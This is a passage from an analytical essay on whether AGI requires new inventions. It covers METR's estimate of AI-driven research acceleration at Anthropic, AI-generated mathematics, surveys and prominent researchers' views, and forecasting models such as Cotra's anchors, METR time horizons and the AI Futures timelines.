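| Kirgis and colleagues | People | All the engineering, and an answer to the question | The original authors, who rejected both |

### How much faster research has become

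All this help might still not speed up progress. The best outside evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

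METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have taken it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools were much worse than today's, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to doubt self-reported gains.

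Individuals can also become more productive without speeding up the whole company as much. Anthropic says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and everything else became instant, Amdahl's law says research could go at most 20 times faster. A doubling is far below that limit, so people must still be waiting for other things. Anthropic says one of these is the review of all the new code.

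METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index behind it favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, although METR takes no payment for its work.

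Those redactions matter more than the error range for the question of whether AI can invent its successors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company won't reveal exactly what is driving the speed-up because others could copy it. So outsiders can't tell whether Claude came up with new methods or helped people test their own ideas faster. The second seems more likely for now. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

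### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, says that some observers see AI's growing role in companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming. This would create a feedback loop in which better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly discoveries get harder.

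A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When methods become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>(1−r)/r</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

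| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1, until something outside the model stops it, but keeps slowing when r is below 1, even though no person is delaying it.

We can't infer r from Anthropic's doubled pace, because people still do part of the work and a company can get a large one-time gain from handing tasks over to AI. Estimating r from history requires knowing how fast methods have improved, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Twice as many AI researchers would have to share the same computers, and more thinking wouldn't make a large training run finish sooner.

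Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain their present pace. METR's finding makes this less plausible for Anthropic in 2026, when its pace rose. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

### What AI-generated mathematics shows about originality

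Mathematics offers the clearest evidence on whether AI systems can have ideas that no person has had. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which was also behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems. Another result concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, can't equal zero.

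Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. A model can write a wrong proof that looks right, as Google's mathematical agents sometimes did, and a mathematician who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years to check them all.

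Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. Lean will accept a proof of any statement about all numbers that are both even and odd, because no such number exists to contradict it. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or whether any mathematician would care about it.

When an old and well-known problem passes both checks, though, it is hard to argue that the system only repeats what people have written, because many able people had looked for a proof and failed. The model may have found it by trying an enormous number of combinations of known techniques, but much of human mathematics also combines known techniques, and an AI company would be happy to get its next training method that way.

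The manuscripts are weaker evidence that AI systems can choose research questions. People posed the Hodge conjecture and decided that it mattered decades before any computer could work on it. Marc Lackenby rescued a proof that Google's reviewing agent had rejected, which also suggests that, on some problems, people were still better at recognising a good idea.

### Searching for a new paradigm

AI research has checks too, but they are slower and less reliable than Lean. A researcher can change a training method, train a small model and measure its error, but the result may not hold in a bigger model, and the error may not reflect the ability that matters.

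Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems. But it argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That fairly describes how researchers spend their time, but it understates how much the rare ideas contribute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving to the transformer accounts for about 72% of the doublings in efficiency that they could explain.

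However, the transformer is a weak example of a leap that only humans can make. The Google team that designed it could see within days that it scored well on translation. Claude also tested new designs against a fixed score in the speed-up test, though on a much smaller problem. An AI system might have found the transformer in the same way, without knowing that it was starting a new paradigm.

Such a system seems less likely to have kept neural network research going in the years when most researchers had given up on it. Other methods often got better results then, so an agent that pursued the best available score would probably have dropped neural networks too. A few people kept working on neural networks because they expected them to outperform other methods eventually, but no test at the time could have shown that these people were right.

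Companies can partly make up for AI agents' poor judgment by running many of them. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used platform. Suppose each proposes one new method, and one proposal in 10,000 is a breakthrough. That gives three breakthroughs on average, so the system doesn't have to make creative leaps reliably. But if a cheap test wrongly passes one bad idea in 100, about 300 bad ideas get through as well. Finding the three good ones might then take hundreds of expensive training runs. And if all the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may produce no breakthroughs, however many there are.

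Continual learning is a promising target for this kind of search, because people already know what is missing and can test for it. An agent could train a small model on fifty tasks in a row and measure how well the model still performs the first. Searching for an ability that nobody has thought to test would be much harder, because there would be no score to improve.

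## What researchers believe and how their views have changed

Tests and experiments haven't settled what AGI requires, so people on both sides also cite researchers' opinions. The statistic they quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose members work on everything from logic to robots. About three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

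### The AAAI survey of 2025

AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The society received 475 responses, about 67% from academics and 19% from people in companies. Around 20% of all respondents were students. Francesca Rossi, the society's president at the time, gives these figures in her introduction but not the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from them.

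Of the respondents who answered the questions about AGI, 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. TechSpot and other outlets applied this figure to all 475 people surveyed, but respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If a similar share answered the questions about AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. With that many respondents, such a clear majority is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose that topic. The report's chapter on embodied AI warns about the same bias in its own results.

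The answers are evidence only against the claim that scaling will produce AGI. Someone would answer "unlikely" if they thought AGI needed a better combination of existing parts, expected a new method, or thought the money would run out first. The share who believe that a theory of intelligence must come before AGI could be anything from zero to 76%.

The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, while the panel was at work. One respondent might have counted reasoning training as a current approach, and another as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. Fortune (2025) wrote that the survey seemed to back Yann LeCun's view that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI. But the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and a respondent who agreed with LeCun about language models might still reject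 the alternatives he proposes.

Respondents' answers about reasoning give some idea of what the doubters want. Symbolic AI applies logical rules to explicit statements, as Cyc did. About 62% of respondents said that at least half of a system would have to be symbolic AI for it to reason as well as people do, and 25% said at least three-quarters. Combining learning with reasoning methods was rated very important by 77%. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough.

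Symbolic AI is decades old, so these answers fit the design claim better than the theory claim, though some respondents may think that combining it with other methods will take an invention. The percentages are hard to interpret because nobody can say, for example, what fraction of the work is symbolic when a language model solves a logic puzzle by writing and running a program.

The panel didn't agree either. Peter Norvig of Google contributed to the chapter on AGI, although *Position* notes that he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas had written in 2023 that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, another contributor, complained to New Scientist that the vast spending on scaling had come without a comparable effort to understand it. The chapter on embodied AI says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building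 blocks for a capable robot and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles".

### What researchers expected in 2012

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, that came closer to asking what knowledge is missing. Researchers chose from a list the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and could choose as many as they liked.

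| Approach | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Copying methods that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |

About a third of respondents picked a method that nobody yet knows, which is close to claiming that AGI requires a new invention. But they could pick known methods as well, so they weren't saying that AGI was impossible without a new one. Opinions also differed between groups. Among people who attended AGI conferences, 46% picked whole brain emulation, compared with 0% of the most-cited AI researchers.

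The researchers who gave these answers in 2012 did not foresee the next ten years very well, which is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion. Neural networks, hardware and data have driven most of the progress since then, and cognitive science, the most popular choice, has contributed much less. Cognitive science could still turn out to be essential for the last step.

More recent surveys have focused on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's views from April and May 2026 on how large AI's impact will be by 2040 and when various milestones will arrive. Those answers don't show what the panel thinks is missing. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, small differences in wording moved the estimated arrival of AGI by ten to 15 years. The AAAI result rests on a single wording and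 predates the recent jumps on Chollet's puzzles and in AI-generated mathematics.

### Ten positions

Statements by individual researchers are more informative than a percentage because they include reasons. The table classifies ten prominent people by the claim each seems closest to. Several combine two claims, and most were speaking in interviews, where people are less careful than in papers.

| Researcher | When | Closest claim | What is missing, and why |
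|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | November 2024 | Scale | No particular idea. More compute, data and training time have kept improving models since he worked on speech recognition in 2014 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | March 2026 | Scale, but expects an invention | Perhaps nothing essential, but he bets that a much better architecture exists |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Spring 2026 | Scale, with refinement | Reliability on some basic tasks. Better pretraining makes all the later training easier |
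| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Scale or invention | Possibly one or two breakthroughs, because models are inconsistent and weak at long-term planning |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | November 2025 | Invention | Good generalisation. Models need far more examples than people and transfer less of what they learn |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | 2025 | Invention | A world model, because text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting |
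| Rich Sutton, reinforcement learning pioneer | September 2025 | Invention | Learning from experience in pursuit of a goal. Language models imitate people instead |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | October 2025 | Design, with some invention | Separate parts for different kinds of thinking, because the human mind has them |
| François Chollet, designer of the ARC puzzles | 2025 | Invention | The ability to build a new solution from known pieces when a problem is unfamiliar |
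| Andrej Karpathy, co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | Design and invention | Continual learning and better use of computers, among other things. He thinks the problems are hard but solvable |

None of the ten clearly holds that a theory of intelligence has to come first. Sutton comes closest. He has said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. But his research is mostly about learning algorithms, and he would presumably be happy for them to work before anyone could fully explain them. Amodei expects scaling to keep working even though he says nobody has explained why it works so well. So the people who argue most about AGI in public mainly disagree about whether it needs an invention, although they often describe the argument as one about science.

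Researchers who say AGI needs a new invention can mean very different things. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how much of a new paradigm AGI needs, and its list of past landmarks includes both the first neural networks of the 1950s and the reasoning models of 2024. Reasoning models took a few years of work on existing language models, whereas LeCun wants to replace the way models learn. Hassabis is somewhere between these positions. Marcus lists him among those "no longer on board" with scaling, but Hassabis has also said that scaled-up versions of today's systems could turn out to be the whole of an AGI.

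Brockman's view is the hardest to check. According to R&D World, he puts OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expects to get there within a couple of years with a system that is still "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. He doesn't explain what the percentage measures. More training may well close the remaining gap if it consists of many small weaknesses, but if it includes lasting memory, the remaining work could be harder than everything before it.

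Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a reason to doubt that progress is as steady as it feels. It describes maintaining language models as a game of "whack-a-mole", in which more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers. One example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant should then switch. When people changed the puzzle so that switching no longer made sense, models often recommended it anyway. Developers fixed those particular prompts, but small changes could make the models fail again.

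This is a good reason to give little weight to improvement on well-known trick questions. Astra's high scores on private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to explain this way, because even a model trained on similar games would have had to apply what it learned to new ones.

### Altman's search for a better architecture

In January 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In March 2026, he bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. He said he would look for such a breakthrough with AI's help.

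In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus calls Altman's statement "a significant retrenchment". He adds that Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI was "not built right" and that Mark Zuckerberg had delayed Meta's latest model. He concludes that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling.

But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman doesn't say that AGI needs a new architecture. He could believe that existing architectures are enough and still expect someone to find a better one. His comparison even suggests a gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM had reached a factor of about 350 by 2023. If the next architecture brought a similar gain, a company without it could in principle match its results by using about 350 times as much compute. That much compute might be unaffordable,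 which would make the new architecture necessary in practice, but Altman didn't make that argument.

Marcus is right that the emphasis has changed, and a company that knows how to build AGI might be expected to talk mainly about building it. But Marcus's comparison starts in January 2025, when Altman was most confident, and Altman's views haven't moved steadily away from scaling. In November 2023, Altman told an audience in Cambridge that language models could still improve a lot but that reaching AGI would take another breakthrough. OpenAI introduced reasoning training the following year, and by January 2025 he may have thought this was the breakthrough.

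The other two examples are weaker. Musk's remark seems to be about how he had organised his company, and a company can delay a model for many reasons unrelated to the limits of scaling.

### Sutskever and the return to research

Sutskever's change is more substantial, since he did as much as anyone to persuade the field that scale matters. In 2012 he helped build AlexNet, the neural network that beat all its rivals at recognising the photographs in ImageNet. As late as March 2023, he argued that a system trained to predict the next token could surpass people, because predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it, including what an unusually wise person would say.

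By late 2024, Ilya Sutskever was telling a machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. His argument concerns a shortage of data, so it doesn't by itself show that the method is flawed. With enough new data, perhaps generated by other models, scaling could resume.

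In an interview a year later, quoted in Transformer, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, after which it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In the same interview, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

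Soon after the interview, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. This is a clear version of the invention claim. It doesn't require progress to plateau, but it does need evidence that models will still lack this missing element as they grow. Astra's ability to learn small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people counts somewhat against his view, although Astra had far more preparation beforehand.

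The labels "age of scaling" and "age of research" are too loose to rely on much. Sutskever told Reuters in November 2024 that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but a year later he put most of that decade in the age of research. Both descriptions are defensible because researchers were inventing and scaling at the same time, as the history of the transformer shows.

### LeCun, Sutton and claims of reversal

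LeCun's view has mostly stayed the same, although it can look as if he reversed it. In 2017 he argued that engineers usually build things before anyone understands them. In 2020 he compared scaling up language models with building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon, and by 2025 he was telling reporters that scaling them would not lead to human-level AI. These criticisms don't contradict his 2017 argument, because he had never said that one kind of model would be enough. He still wants to build first and explain later, but he thinks most of the industry is building the wrong thing.

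His main reason is that text contains too little information about the world. In a March 2024 interview he compared a language model's training data with what a child sees. A leading model had trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

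16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

By this calculation, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. However, most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children who are born blind receive almost none of this data and still grow up with general intelligence. They do touch and move things, so their case doesn't contradict LeCun's wider point about learning from the physical world, but his comparison with vision is much weaker than it first appears.

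LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). During training, part of a video is hidden. One network turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another uses that list to predict the summary of the hidden part. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the actual one, rather than the difference between pixels. If a car is approaching a junction lined with trees, the system can learn to predict that the car will turn without predicting how every leaf will move. Designers have to prevent the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make every prediction perfect.

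A system that can predict the effects of its own actions could plan by comparing several actions before choosing one. *Transformer* reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of such a system, moved objects it had never seen before. This is encouraging, but the tasks were short and simple, and language models could do a far wider range of tasks. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so LeCun objects less to the transformer than to training models to predict every token or pixel.

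Sutton's criticism of language models follows from "The Bitter Lesson", which didn't mention them but recommended general methods that discover things for themselves. He argues that a language model learns what people would say and, without a goal in the world, has no way to find out whether it was right. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would make language models another example of his lesson. R&D World nevertheless says that he "publicly reversed course" on them. Sutton did write to Marcus to praise his criticism of language models, and Marcus tells audiences that Sutton has come round to his view.

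Reasoning training partly answers this complaint, since it rewards a model for reaching a correct answer rather than for imitating people. But developers set the tasks, and the model stops learning when training ends. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from its own experience.

Marcus has changed his views less than anyone else in the table. In an older talk, summarised in O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he said that AGI might need other paradigms for common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning. In his 2022 Nautilus essay on the limits of deep learning, he described a network that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. He dates his central argument, that these systems fail outside what they were trained on, to 1998.

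Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine different ways of reasoning. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. It does one job extremely well, which makes it an odd example for a claim about general intelligence. Marcus also says that AGI may not be the right goal for now. That is a reasonable opinion about what society should build, but it has no bearing on what building AGI would take.

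### Interests and reputations

Companies that sell AI have an interest in saying that AGI is near and that they know how to reach it. Fortune points out that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. Many researchers regard the predictions as marketing, according to The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). Belief in scaling is especially convenient for a company that can raise more money than its rivals.

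The sceptics have interests too. If scaling is enough, academics without huge computers have little to contribute, and Rossi acknowledges in her introduction to the AAAI report that the concentration of hardware in companies raises questions about the role of academic research. Rossi works for IBM, which isn't among the leaders in building the largest models. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes her as saying that AI must "truly understand, not just predict" to get anywhere near AGI. In the AAAI report's chapter on reasoning, only 37% of respondents thought that reasoning has to guarantee correct results. The chapter's leaders include experts on formal methods that give such guarantees, and the chapter suggests communicating the importance of those methods better.

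LeCun and Sutskever now run companies that depend on there being something better than current language models. LeCun was already criticising language models when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Amodei, similarly, believed in scaling years before he had a company to finance. This is good evidence that LeCun and Amodei mean what they say, but it isn't evidence that either is right.

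Reputation may affect people more than money does. Marcus says that his 2022 essay got him "excommunicated" from the field, and he has made much the same argument for more than two decades, so giving it up would hurt his reputation. He now writes that scaling was never going to lead to AGI "and it hasn't". It is true that scaling hasn't, but no other approach has either. He also claims credit for predicting that GPT-5 would disappoint people. It did disappoint many users, but it was still a large improvement on GPT-4, scoring about twice as high on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

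Changing the definition of AGI is another way to avoid having been wrong. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, has said that AGI already exists. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, so by most people's definition he was saying that AGI hasn't arrived. Sceptics can make the definition stricter by treating each ability as unimportant once a machine has it. Chollet is unusual because he published tests before he knew how systems would do on them, and readily accepted that o3's success on the first one was important.

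## What each view implies for forecasts

People who think known methods are enough can estimate a date for AGI by projecting when developers will have enough computing power, or when some measured ability will reach human level. People who think an idea is missing can't do this, because nobody can measure how close a researcher is to having an idea. They can only look at how long such ideas have taken in the past.

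### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast from computing power is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Moravec had estimated when computers would match the speed of a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train something as capable as a brain, and when somebody would pay for it. Her calculation has four steps:

1. She took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second as her central estimate for a brain.
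2. She needed a comparison, or "anchor", for the amount of training. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a lifetime of learning. Counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors gives about 10<sup>41</sup>. She put most of her weight on figures in between, based on how much more data neural networks need as they grow.
3. She projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast methods would improve and how much companies would spend.
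4. She found the year in which each amount became affordable and averaged the results.

Sarma and colleagues give her median date as about 2050.

The anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. The lowest is a human lifetime's worth of computation. Developers have since used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train leading models, over ten times that amount by Cotra's figures, and they don't have AGI. Either brains do more computation than she assumed, or they learn by a much better method than language models do. Many supporters of the invention claim suspect the latter.

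Cotra's growth rates were also too low. She expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, methods to become twice as efficient every two or three years, and spending to double every two years in the long run. Together, these make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. If AGI takes ten billion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 did, that rate reaches the target around 2045. But training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year by Epoch AI's count, and methods were improving nearly threefold a year by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute was therefore growing about thirteenfold a year, which moves the date to 2029. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that analysts who put newer trends into Cotra's model get dates around 2030. However, nobody knows yet whether ten billion, or any other target, is right.

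### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now prefer to extrapolate what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of four-hour tasks. These times measure how long a person takes, and the model may need only minutes.

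METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. Its latest update is by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relies on a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the two rates give these dates:

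| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Nobody knows which row, if any, would amount to AGI. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a median three years to AGI on the horizon growing tenfold a year. The forecast allows for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' compute and they can't keep expanding it as fast. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't started by November.

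The measurements are rough, especially for the best models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over ten doublings, that difference moves a forecast by almost seven months.

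The fitted curve can also be misleading. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at very long tasks. Success on those tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model fails them. An employer might care more about 99% reliability, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring that would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

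A bigger problem is that the tasks leave out features of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

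The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models' judgment improves more slowly than their coding, the table's dates apply to only part of what AGI requires.

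In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, AI completed real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and broken tools.

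If the trend holds, a gap of that size matters less than it seems, because even a hundredfold error in the starting point adds fewer than seven doublings, or about two years at the recent rate. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best evidence against using METR's chart to predict dates. However, staff probably give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is.

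### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the group's model, AI first automates coding, then develops enough "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) to replace human researchers, and then improves itself.

In late 2025, AI Futures Project redesigned its model, which moved its date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term means a system so good that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The dates changed partly because the trend in METR's data was faster, and partly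 because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one.

That number was always a guess, and the AI Futures Project came to consider this a huge weakness of the method. In August 2026 it gave more weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simplest version of this approach assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

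Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2, based partly on an Anthropic survey in which staff reported an average of 4, but people have misjudged their own speed with AI before. Starting from 1.04 instead moves the date to 2030. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that probably underestimated the effect.

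The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

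| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's measure of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

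All the forecasters think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The February date deserves the least trust. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, either the model or the report of the event may be wrong. Keeping only the fastest runs ignores both possibilities. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in their model, and adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, gives a later date. But their biggest piece of evidence is METR's uncertain and heavily redacted report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

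The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. That is a fair question about the forecasters, but an outside check is better evidence than a company's own claim.

All these methods assume that research taste will keep improving along some trend. AI Futures mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's results on judgment tasks suggest the opposite. If good judgment needs a new method, progress could level off shortly before researchers become unnecessary.

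### How long to wait for a missing idea

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 what someone who knew almost nothing about AI should expect. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains his method. Each year of research counts as one attempt at AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Davidson first picks a probability p for the first year, and each failure then lowers the estimate. After n failed years, the next year's chance is:

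1 / (1/p + n)

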